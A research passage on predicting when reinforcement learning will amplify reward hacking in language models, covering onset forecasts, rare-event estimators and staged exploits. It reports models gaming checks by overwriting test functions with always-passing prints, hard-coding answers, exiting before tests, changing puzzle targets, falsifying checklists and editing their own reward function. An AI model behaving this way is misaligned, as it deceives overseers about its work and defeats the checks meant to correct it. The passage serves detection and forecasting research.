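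Wang and colleagues tried to explain the timing with an odds ratio, which compares how common the favoured feature is among successful outputs (those with a rubric score above 0.5) and unsuccessful ones. Suppose that 10% of successful outputs and 15% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 10 to 90, or 0.11, for successful outputs and 15 to 85, or 0.18, for unsuccessful ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.63. The ratio is below 1 because self-praise is more common among unsuccessful outputs. If a feature is more common among successful outputs, the ratio is above 1, and training for the task makes the feature more common even before the bonus has much effect.

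| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Onset here is the step at which two signals have both crossed their thresholds: the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice of thresholds made little difference for most settings, but for the format bias, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

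Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio always goes with a later onset. The probability of two sets of three both lining up this way by chance is 1 in 36. Across datasets the pattern is weaker. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with other bonus sizes and report that shortcuts with lower odds ratios consistently took longer to discover, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct has a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal occurs with a bonus of 1.

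The researchers computed the odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, when the bonus was already part of the reward, so it also doesn't measure the starting policy. In the HealthBench tone setting, that window ends only eight steps before onset. The ratio changes with the length of the window. For the format bias, it is 0.86 over 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. A developer could compute the same ratio from samples drawn before training and add it to a count of exploits, but CHERRL doesn't show whether that version would predict anything.

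An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the feature is, which matters for the two settings where the model never exploited the bias (tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench). Wang and colleagues suggest that the favoured features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover in time. That would fit the pattern described so far for initial rates, but they offer it as a hypothesis and report no starting rates to check it against.

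One of their measurements does use the untrained model. They explicitly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, in 300 trials per bias. It succeeded 100% of the time with the favoured words, 98.7% with the tone, 95% with self-praise, and 66% with the format. The format bias was also the only one that spread slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. On HealthBench, the favoured words went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps. Asking the model to perform an exploit on purpose takes little compute and may give some idea of how fast the exploit would spread once found, but the evidence is tentative because only one of the six cases was slow.

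Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 made the biases begin earlier, but by less than one might expect. The HealthBench word bias began at step 70 instead of step 133, and the format bias began at step 262 instead of step 316.

### Countdown-Code before and after fine-tuning

As discussed earlier, Countdown-Code shows that a low starting rate doesn't rule out later hacking. Several models learned the exploit after fine-tuning on a little cheating, although they started from a hacking rate that Khalifa and colleagues describe as nearly zero.

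The strength of this warning depends on what "nearly zero" means, and the published description fits both a rate of about 1% and a much lower one. About 187 of the 15,599 fine-tuning examples were cheats, so a model that reproduced this mixture faithfully would cheat in 1.2% of its outputs. That would look like nearly zero on a chart that runs to 100%, but a sample of 250 outputs would contain at least one cheat about 95% of the time. If the true rate was far lower, the models amplified cheating that a small audit would probably not have found.

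The cheating examples caused the hacking in at least one case. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. With the examples left in, the model's hacking rate exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Both runs began near zero, so a developer who recorded the starting rates only to the nearest few per cent could not have told them apart.

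Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned three models, each with about three billion parameters, on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. In all three models, hacking rose most slowly after fine-tuning on the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B ended at around 80% hacking with every set. The two Qwen models levelled off at 45 to 52% with the 10% and 20% sets, but with the 5% set Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%.

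The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% hacking with the original data, which contained 187 cheating examples, but reached about 80% with the 5% set, which contained 100. This would be expected if fine-tuning sets the initial exploit rate roughly to the proportion of cheating in the data, as Lyu and colleagues found for their planted patterns. The Countdown-Code experiment doesn't report the initial rate for each proportion, so it is a guess that the same thing happened there.

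It is also unclear why Llama-3.1-8B resisted the exploit after the original fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in the models' earlier training. The Llama family isn't immune, since the smaller Llama model hacked readily after stronger fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B may have learned less of the cheating and so started from a lower rate, which a careful count would have revealed. It may instead have started from the same rate but changed differently during training, in which case no count would have helped. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

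The models also differed in how they cheated. In every one of its exploits, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. In the published example, it fails to make 57, writes an expression equal to 175, and changes the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen cheating examples, almost always rewrote the test file instead. An audit limited to test file edits would have detected no exploits in the smaller model, before or after training.

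### The four experiments compared

For comparison, the table includes the judge study's six runs with two planted patterns. A dash means there is no comparable figure. "Per step" is the expected number of exploits, or attempts, in the first training step.

| Experiment | Measured at the start | Per step | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, two planted patterns | Exploit rate of 1.3 to 1.8% for the winner | 3.2 to 4.6 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Onset at steps 40 to 60 |
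| Prime Intellect, "copper" | 0.31% of stories | 0.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Half of stories at step 45 |
| Prime Intellect, "Tuesday" | 0.16% of stories | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 47.7% of stories at step 100 |
| Overwritten test | Attempts in 0.09% of outputs | 0.23 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | More exploits than correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps |
| Wang and colleagues, CHERRL | Odds ratios of 0.53 to 1.09, over the first 60 steps | – | – | Six of eight settings hacked, onset at steps 68 to 478 |
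| Khalifa and colleagues, no fine-tuning | – | – | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Two of eight models hacked |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 1.2% cheating in fine-tuning data | "Nearly zero" | – | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Several models hacked within 100 steps, Llama-3.1-8B did not |

The outcome column uses different definitions of onset. In the judge study, onset is a rise of five percentage points. For Prime Intellect, it is the point where the exploit appears in half of all outputs, and in the overwritten-test runs, it is the point where exploits outnumber correct solutions. An exploit reaches the last two thresholds later in its growth, so the numbers for the word and coding experiments would be smaller under the judge study's definition.

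### Why the judge study's dates don't carry over

The overwritten-test experiment had 256 rollouts per step, the same as the judge study, which makes it a good test of whether the timing formula works elsewhere. With 0.23 attempts per step, the formula gives

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 × (−1.47) = 7.15

or about step 1,280. The runs the formula came from scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.38 in log t, which gives a 90% window from about step 680 to step 2,400. The exploit actually took over by step 100, some 13 to 16 times sooner than predicted, and by a stricter definition of onset. The judge study's lowest exposure for a pattern that took off was 1.92 per step. The overwritten test began at about an eighth of that, so a developer who applied this threshold would have expected no exploitation in a 200-step run.

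Lyu and colleagues never proposed using the formula this way, but a developer who wants a date before training will be tempted to borrow one, which leads to this result.

The most obvious explanation for the error is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It was 70 times higher in the overwritten-test runs than in the judge study. Under the square law, the time an exploit needs is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a 70-fold increase would bring step 1,280 forward to about step 18, which is more than enough to account for the error. This calculation probably overstates the effect, however, because the two experiments may not have updated their models in the same way. The overwritten-test runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Lyu and colleagues list no such method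 among their settings. Developers commonly use higher learning rates with LoRA, and the same rate doesn't change a model by the same amount with LoRA as without it.

The other experiments fit this explanation reasonably well. "Tuesday" began with about the same number of rewarded outputs per step as the overwritten test, at a similar learning rate, and appeared in nearly half of all outputs at step 100. Countdown-Code used a learning rate only three times that of the judge study, and its hacking didn't obviously begin sooner than the formula predicts. If its fine-tuned models cheated in 1.2% of outputs, and if each step used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts, they began with about three exploits per step. The formula then predicts onset at about step 89, and the reported onset was within 100 steps. Countdown-Code's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also used LoRA, which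 suggests that LoRA without a high learning rate doesn't speed up hacking much. All of this depends on the guess about what "nearly zero" meant.

Still, none of the four experiments varied the learning rate while holding the rest fixed, and other differences push in the same direction. The only exploit in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 2.6 in a group of eight. The reinforcement of harmless attempts, which the exposure formula ignores, would also have helped the test-overwriting exploit spread.

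Correcting for learning rate might not be enough. From "copper" to "forgotten", the number of rewarded stories per step rises 25-fold, but the time to reach half of all stories falls only by a factor of four, from 45 steps to 11. The judge study's formula predicts a fall by a factor of about 28. Part of the discrepancy comes from using 50% as the threshold, since every word takes some time to cover the last stretch, however common it was at the start. Even so, the discrepancy means that a developer can't safely take the formula's slope from one setup and adjust only its level to fit another.

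Rankings are more reliable. The words took off in order of their starting rates, the biases within each CHERRL dataset took off in order of their odds ratios, and all three models in the Countdown-Code dose experiment were slowest to hack after the smallest dose. Each of these comparisons kept the training recipe the same and varied only the exploit or how much of it the model had picked up. The ranking is no longer reliable when the model also changes, as the Llama-3.1-8B result shows. A ranking also gives no cut-off below which exploits are harmless. "Tuesday", "copper", "ocean" and the overwritten test would all have counted as safe under the judge study's threshold, but within about 100 steps each had spread to roughly half of the model's outputs or overtaken its correct solutions.

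## Estimating exploit rates too small to count

A few thousand samples are enough to detect exploits that start out as common as the word "Tuesday" or the overwritten test function. An exploit that starts at one in a million would take millions of samples to find, but a long training run could still find it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem *low-probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model shows a behaviour that random sampling would almost never catch.

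There are two main approaches. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from a process that produces exploits more often than the model does, then corrects for the difference. *Extreme-value extrapolation* measures the most exploitable prompts in a small set and projects how much worse the worst prompt in a large set would be. Researchers have mostly tested both on harmful answers to users. The one study that tried importance sampling on coding exploits got badly wrong estimates when the exploits were rare.

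### Importance sampling

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying these together gives the probability that the model would write a particular opening. Importance sampling uses this in four steps:

1. Draw m openings from a *proposal*, which is a second model or some other process whose openings often lead to exploits.
2. Have the model under audit write the rest of each output.
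3. Check which outputs are exploits.
4. Weight each exploit by how likely the audited model was to write that opening itself, relative to the proposal, and average over all m outputs.

As a formula:

estimated exploit rate = (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the opening of the i-th output, and Eᵢ is 1 if that output is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening has probability p(yᵢ) under the audited model and q(yᵢ) under the proposal.

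In the leap-year task, the tests cover only four years. Suppose the starting policy begins its reasoning with "The tests only cover four years" once in 10,000 attempts, and half of those attempts end in hard-coded answers. These exploits make up 0.005% of its outputs, so 1,000 plain samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing one. A proposal that writes this opening 20% of the time would produce it about 200 times in 1,000 samples, leading to about 100 exploits. Each exploit has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 0.005%, which matches the true rate.

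Now suppose the policy also exploits the tests by accident. 30% of its outputs begin with "Leap years are divisible by four", and one in 1,000 of those omits the exceptions but still passes. This adds 0.03 percentage points to the exploit rate, six times as much as deliberate exploits. The proposal writes this opening only once in 10,000 samples, so an audit of 1,000 samples would almost never include an accidental exploit. The estimate would then be about 0.005%, when the true rate is 0.035%. In about one audit in 10,000, an accidental exploit would appear with a weight of 0.3/0.0001, or 3,000, and raise the estimate to about 300%.

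Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimate is right on average over all possible audits. In this example, that is only because one audit with an absurdly high estimate offsets thousands with low ones. A common safeguard is to draw some openings from the audited model itself. If a tenth of them come from that model, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the 300% estimate. But an audit of 1,000 samples would then include only about 100 with openings from the audited model, and would still usually miss the accidental route.

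Because the estimate is never negative and is right on average, it can be ten times too high in at most a tenth of audits, but it can be far too low in nearly all of them. A high estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that exploits occur, while a low one is weak evidence that they are rare.

The method saves a lot of sampling when the proposal covers the main routes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often five safety-trained models would give a harmful answer to each of 313 requests. The proposal for each model was the same model with a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which made it refuse less often. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples.

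That comparison left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it tests the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are much lower. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate is five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting harmful answers in any practical number of samples. Among 25 rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 0.15%.

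### A test on coding exploits

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applied importance sampling to reward hacking. It generated about 1,200 programming problems with djinn, a library for building deliberately flawed graders. Each problem comes with a flawed grader and a secure one, and an exploit is a program that passes the flawed grader but fails the secure one. The flawed graders have 26 kinds of flaw. One grader treats a clean exit as success, so a program can pass by quitting without doing anything. Another leaves the expected answers in a module the program can import, and a third skips every test if the code contains a certain phrase. Each prompt includes a hint, such as a fake debugging trace, that reveals enough to carry out the exploit. The researchers kept only problems that DeepSeek's V3 chat model had failed to solve.

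They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints as its exploit rate rose. They chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because it allowed more experiments, its learning curve was more predictable, and they kept running into compatibility problems with their reinforcement learning software. They describe the training data inconsistently. According to one passage, the model was trained on 14 kinds of exploit and tested on ten others, but according to another, it was trained on the test problems. The comparison of estimated and measured rates makes sense either way.

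For the proposal, EleutherAI fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When allowed to reason, this copy still exploited the checker in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention. The researchers took the first five or more words of that reasoning and had the model under study continue from them.

The fine-tuning hadn't trained the copy's reasoning directly, so the researchers expected that the model under study would still be fairly likely to produce the copy's openings. They compared these with openings from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and with openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy led to exploits 4.1% of the time, about 140 times the natural rate. Qwen's openings led to exploits almost as often, but the model under study was far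 less likely to produce them. It was also less likely to produce Claude's, which led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

The researchers also counted exploits in outputs without any supplied opening, using 64 outputs per problem at the earlier checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Estimated / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
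| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.000011 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate there is based on only two exploits, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, is more than 10,000 times the estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. A few exploits with very large weights could produce such values, as in the 300% audit in the example.

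An error this large would mislead a developer. In a run of 76,800 rollouts, the length Lyu and colleagues used, the measured rate would give about 22 exploits even without amplification, while the estimate would predict one exploit in about 4,300 such runs. If the developer used the estimate to forecast when exploits would reach 10% of outputs, the forecast would be about three times too late under steady log growth and about 100,000 times too late under the square law.

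### Why the openings missed most exploits

To find out what had gone wrong, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the naturally occurring exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

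Early in training, most exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, like the accidental exploits in the leap-year example. The supplied openings were about exploiting the checker from the start, so they sampled a kind of reasoning the model rarely used and missed the kind that produced most of its exploits. A word search can miss less explicit reasoning, and four exploits is a small sample, but 35 of the 56 cases at checkpoint 15 show the same pattern.

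The method might work better for exploits that take deliberate effort. Four kinds, which generally needed more complicated code, didn't appear naturally until checkpoint 25, where the estimate for them was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to the measured 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. But the close match may be luck, because the estimate at checkpoint 15 was 9,000 times lower than at checkpoint 25, and the estimate at checkpoint 44 was five times too low.

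EleutherAI also used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would exceed 10% of outputs. Ranking by slope placed all six cases that exceeded 10% above all ten that didn't, for an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers doubt that this result would carry over to real reinforcement learning runs, because only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits, and that model is easy to tell apart from models trained on unrelated data. A developer also can't calculate a slope before training starts, because it requires at least two checkpoints.

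### Estimators that rely less on a guess

Wu and Hilton had already pointed out that importance sampling depends on a search for cases that trigger the behaviour, and that the estimate is zero if the search finds none. In their experiments, only the inputs were random. They fed random text to transformers with one, two or four layers, always took the most probable next token, and asked how often that token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these with about four billion samples, then tested estimators limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

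One alternative estimates the probability of a target token without having to find an input that triggers it. It records the model's final internal activations on n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. With 65,000 real samples, there are about four billion combinations, so the estimate can be above zero even if none of the real samples produced the token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods were more accurate than plain sampling.

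Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the pairing method tends to overestimate rare events because two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Their method breaks a rare event into less rare steps. For example, six steps that each have a 10% chance make up a one-in-a-million event. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did better than the pairing method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the pairing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a run is safe should probably prefer overestimates to underestimates. But this work concerns single tokens from tiny models, and it is unclear how to extend it to a program that manipulates its own tests.

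Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, handle complete outputs without a proposal. Their method samples only from the original model but concentrates on partial outputs that look promising:

1. Start a fixed number of outputs with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Pause at regular intervals and group the partial outputs, at first by the model's internal activations and later by how strongly the text already shows the behaviour.
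3. Copy outputs in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
4. At the end, add up the weights of the outputs that show the behaviour.

The estimate stays unbiased even when the grouping is poor, although it may vary a great deal. For one prompt to a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, about 12 in a million continuations were toxic. Plain sampling with 14,336 outputs would find none about 84% of the time. One of the better versions of the method returned zero in only 3% of runs, and the average of its estimates was within about 4% of the reference rate. Individual runs still varied by more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. When the researchers grouped outputs by toxicity score alone, the method did worse than plain sampling.

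Liu and colleagues also widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Two proposals, one built with the method of Angell and colleagues, targeted only the most toxic stories. Both gave estimates within 8% of the reference for those stories but fell about 60% short for the widest definition, where the weighted ensemble stayed within 15%. A proposal built around known exploits would similarly underestimate the total rate if the policy had also found others.

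This method still needs some early sign of where an output is heading. An accidental exploit may look like ordinary reasoning until the last few lines, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the method on exploits.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Extreme-value extrapolation deals with a different gap, between the prompts a developer has sampled and the many more that training will use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed it to predict failures after a model's release from a much smaller set of test queries. It works as follows:

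1. For each of m prompts, estimate p, the chance that a single output shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of the m prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the top prompt, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that share.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

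The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called the Gumbel, whose tail is close to a straight line on these axes.

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 of 100,000 training prompts. The tenth most exploitable has an exploit rate p of 0.1%, the most exploitable has a rate of 1%, and the fitted line passes through both. From the tenth prompt to the first, the share of prompts that are at least as exploitable falls tenfold, and −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Extending the line lowers −log p by another third for each further factor of ten, to 3.1 for the most exploitable of 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for the most exploitable of 100,000. These values correspond to exploit rates of 4.6% and 13%. With groups of 16, the chance of at least one exploit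 in a prompt's group would be about 15% for the most exploitable prompt in the sample and about 89% for the most exploitable in the full set.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence, so they could calculate its probability without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

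An exploit audit would have to sample whole outputs, as Jones and colleagues did in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

The forecast assumes that the sampled prompts come from the same distribution as the rest. If the sample contains only mathematics problems, it can't show how exploitable the coding problems are. The forecast also assumes that ten prompts are enough to reveal the shape of the tail, which makes it sensitive to which prompts are sampled. The developer must also be able to measure the exploit rate on about ten prompts. If plain sampling finds exploits on only two or three, there are too few data points to fit a line.

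Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to get those measurements with less compute. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods, using estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. They report reliable forecasts, but they split the requests randomly and each original request had 25 rewrites, so versions of the same request almost certainly ended up in both groups.

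Extreme-value extrapolation forecasts how a fixed model will behave under more queries, but not how a model will behave as training changes it. Each update changes the probabilities behind the fitted line, and the method doesn't model those changes. A developer can use it to estimate how likely the starting model is to exploit the environment on the worst unsampled prompts. This is useful because an exploit that is common on a few prompts can spread to others through the model's shared weights, but the estimate doesn't show whether it will.

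### Searching for prompts and amplifying early changes

Some researchers search for prompts that bring out a rare behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a described behaviour. From these it calculates a *propensity bound*, which is a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behaviour appears, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. EleutherAI credits the method to Chowdhury, Schwettman and Steinhardt, and suggests starting a similar search from EleutherAI's own openings. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for whole categories of user queries that make a model break its guidelines, so that the results are general enough to occur in real use.

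The developer has already chosen the prompts for a reinforcement learning run, so the exploit rate on prompts specially written by an agent is not the initial exploit rate. The agent's search can still uncover kinds of exploit that the developer hadn't thought to count.

A method from Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, comes closer to predicting what training will do, but it needs the first few steps of the run. In 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed exaggerating the change that those steps have made. At each token, the developer computes the model's logits before and after the steps and samples from

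amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Goodfire tried this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with one mildly harmful request. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused in all 50,000 samples, and after the full run it complied once in 100. After 5% of the run it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but with amplification it complied once in 25.

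The starting model refused all 50,000 times, which puts its compliance rate below about 0.006%, so compliance became at least 160 times more common. The sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which may partly explain why compliance was so rare at the start. Goodfire says that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is, so it can help identify behaviours to look for but doesn't measure their rates.

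No one seems to have published a test yet of whether importance sampling or extreme-value extrapolation predicts the outcomes of reinforcement learning runs. Deng and colleagues compared onset with counted starting rates and with their simulator's predictions, but didn't try an estimator for rare exploits. They plan to release the data from their 325 runs, which include more than 19 million rollouts. Other researchers could then estimate rare exploit rates for the same starting models and check whether the estimates improve forecasts of onset.

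## What samples from the starting model miss

Even an exact count of the starting policy's exploits can lead to a wrong forecast. The audit may miss an exploit that training later makes common, or flag one that never spreads. Missing an exploit is usually worse because it can spoil a whole run, while a false alarm leads to some unnecessary repair work.

### Exploits that no detector recognises

A detector built for known exploits counts every other output as clean. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules covering 14 families of patterns, and they warn that larger policies may find others. The model that used headers and bold text to get favorable judgments from GPT-4o had found one outside those families. Searching the model's reasoning for signs of intent also misses exploits. The early exploits EleutherAI reported mostly came from ordinary-looking reasoning, and in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*,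 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning had no stated rationale.

Showing that a detector misses few exploits requires reading many runs. Kunvar Thaman, who built the benchmark, reviewed 50 runs that its rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't. He disagreed with three of the flags and found no missed exploits. With 50 clean runs, the upper bound on the share of unflagged runs that contain an exploit is 5.8%. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs in the standard environment, so they could be missing almost as many exploits as they catch.

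With a true-reward check, the developer doesn't need to list exploits in advance. The developer grades each rewarded output again with something stricter, such as a hidden test suite or a careful human reader, and sorts the failures into kinds afterwards. The sorted counts also show roughly how much the sample has missed. If f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in n outputs, then

chance that the next output shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

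The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of exploit. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs checked. Suppose a developer checks 4,000 outputs and finds 30 exploits. Fourteen hard-code the expected answers, nine copy a leftover solution file, four exit before the tests run, and the other three each do something different. Three kinds appear once, so the chance of a new kind is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. At 256 rollouts per step, the model would produce a new kind about once every five steps. The total exploit rate is 0.75%, so about a tenth of the model's exploits are of kinds the developer hasn't seen.

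The formula works because a kind with probability p appears exactly once in n outputs with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 outputs miss this kind and the next one shows it. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that the next output shows any new kind. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, states the same identity. The identity holds on average, but the estimate from a single audit can be far off. With three kinds seen once, the 95% interval runs from about 0.015% to 0.22%. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts outputs into kinds. Splitting "hard-codes the answers" into several techniques would probably produce more kinds that appear once and raise the estimate.

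Böhme (2018, *STADS*) brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how much of a habitat's wildlife they haven't yet seen. He points out that it covers only errors the tester's tools can recognise. An audit has the same limit. If an exploit passes both the grader and the true-reward check, the developer counts it as an honest solution, so it never enters f₁.

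The estimate also assumes that the probabilities stay roughly constant. Böhme tested it on a *fuzzer*, a program that generates random inputs to find bugs, which increasingly favours inputs similar to those that revealed new behaviour. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and he expects the distortion to shrink as discoveries slow down. In reinforcement learning, the distortion can grow instead, because an exploit can change the policy faster as it spreads. The estimate is therefore trustworthy only for the first few steps of a run.

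### Exploits that training builds in stages

Training can reach a behaviour in stages, so a finished exploit may be almost absent from the starting policy's outputs, and even a careful check of them may miss it. In some of the judge experiments, the patterns that replaced the first winner had low starting exposures, which is a mild version of this problem.

In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained models on a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattering the user to falsifying a checklist. When the models were then tested in an environment where they could edit their own reward function, some did, though training had never rewarded this. A 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, puts the rate below 1% and notes that neither retraining the models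 to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. It also cautions that such a sequence of environments may not arise naturally.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) had difficulty reproducing the effect in a follow-up, *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They trained GPT-4o-mini on a similar curriculum using *expert iteration*, which samples outputs, keeps the high-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model on them. The model never edited its reward function in three runs, two of which ended early because training on the first two tasks hadn't led to enough gaming on the third. When collecting training examples, the researchers then began showing the model its score after each failed attempt and asking it to reflect before trying again. With this change, the model edited its reward function in two of the three runs, though very rarely.

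Reflection also increased exploitation without any training. In one task, the model could score well only by editing a checklist to claim work it hadn't done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, which puts its rate below about 0.03%. When it could see its score and try again, it made the false edit in 2% of rollouts. Having several attempts per rollout doesn't explain the gap, because even ten independent attempts at 0.03% would succeed only 0.3% of the time. If the training environment shows the model its score or lets it rerun the tests, an audit based on single attempts could therefore miss exploits that the model would find within one training rollout.

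Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed an exploit that changed form during GRPO. They trained two models, with three and four billion parameters, on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. The same sequence occurred with five random seeds for both models:

1. For about the first ten steps, many outputs rewrote the test function, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still checked the solution, and the solution was wrong.
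2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. This exploit dominated the rest of the run.

The starting model attempted many exploits but few were rewarded, so counting only rewarded exploits would have missed most of the attempts. Attempts also became rarer after step 10, so a checkpoint from step 20 could have looked safer than the starting model.

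Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase helped the models learn what kind of output passes. A simpler explanation is that the print-statement version was already present at the start and became more common through ordinary reinforcement. If so, a large enough audit could have found it. Counting print-statement rewrites in the first few batches would help decide between the two explanations.

In these experiments, whether a model returned to the exploit also depended on how often its honest solutions succeeded. With easier problems, the four-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit. The smaller model solved fewer problems and did return to it. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to the exploit sooner.

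Developers can reduce these errors by counting failed attempts and harmless versions of an exploit, and by giving the model the same feedback in the audit as in training. To catch exploits that depend on changes made by training, they also need to sample later checkpoints.

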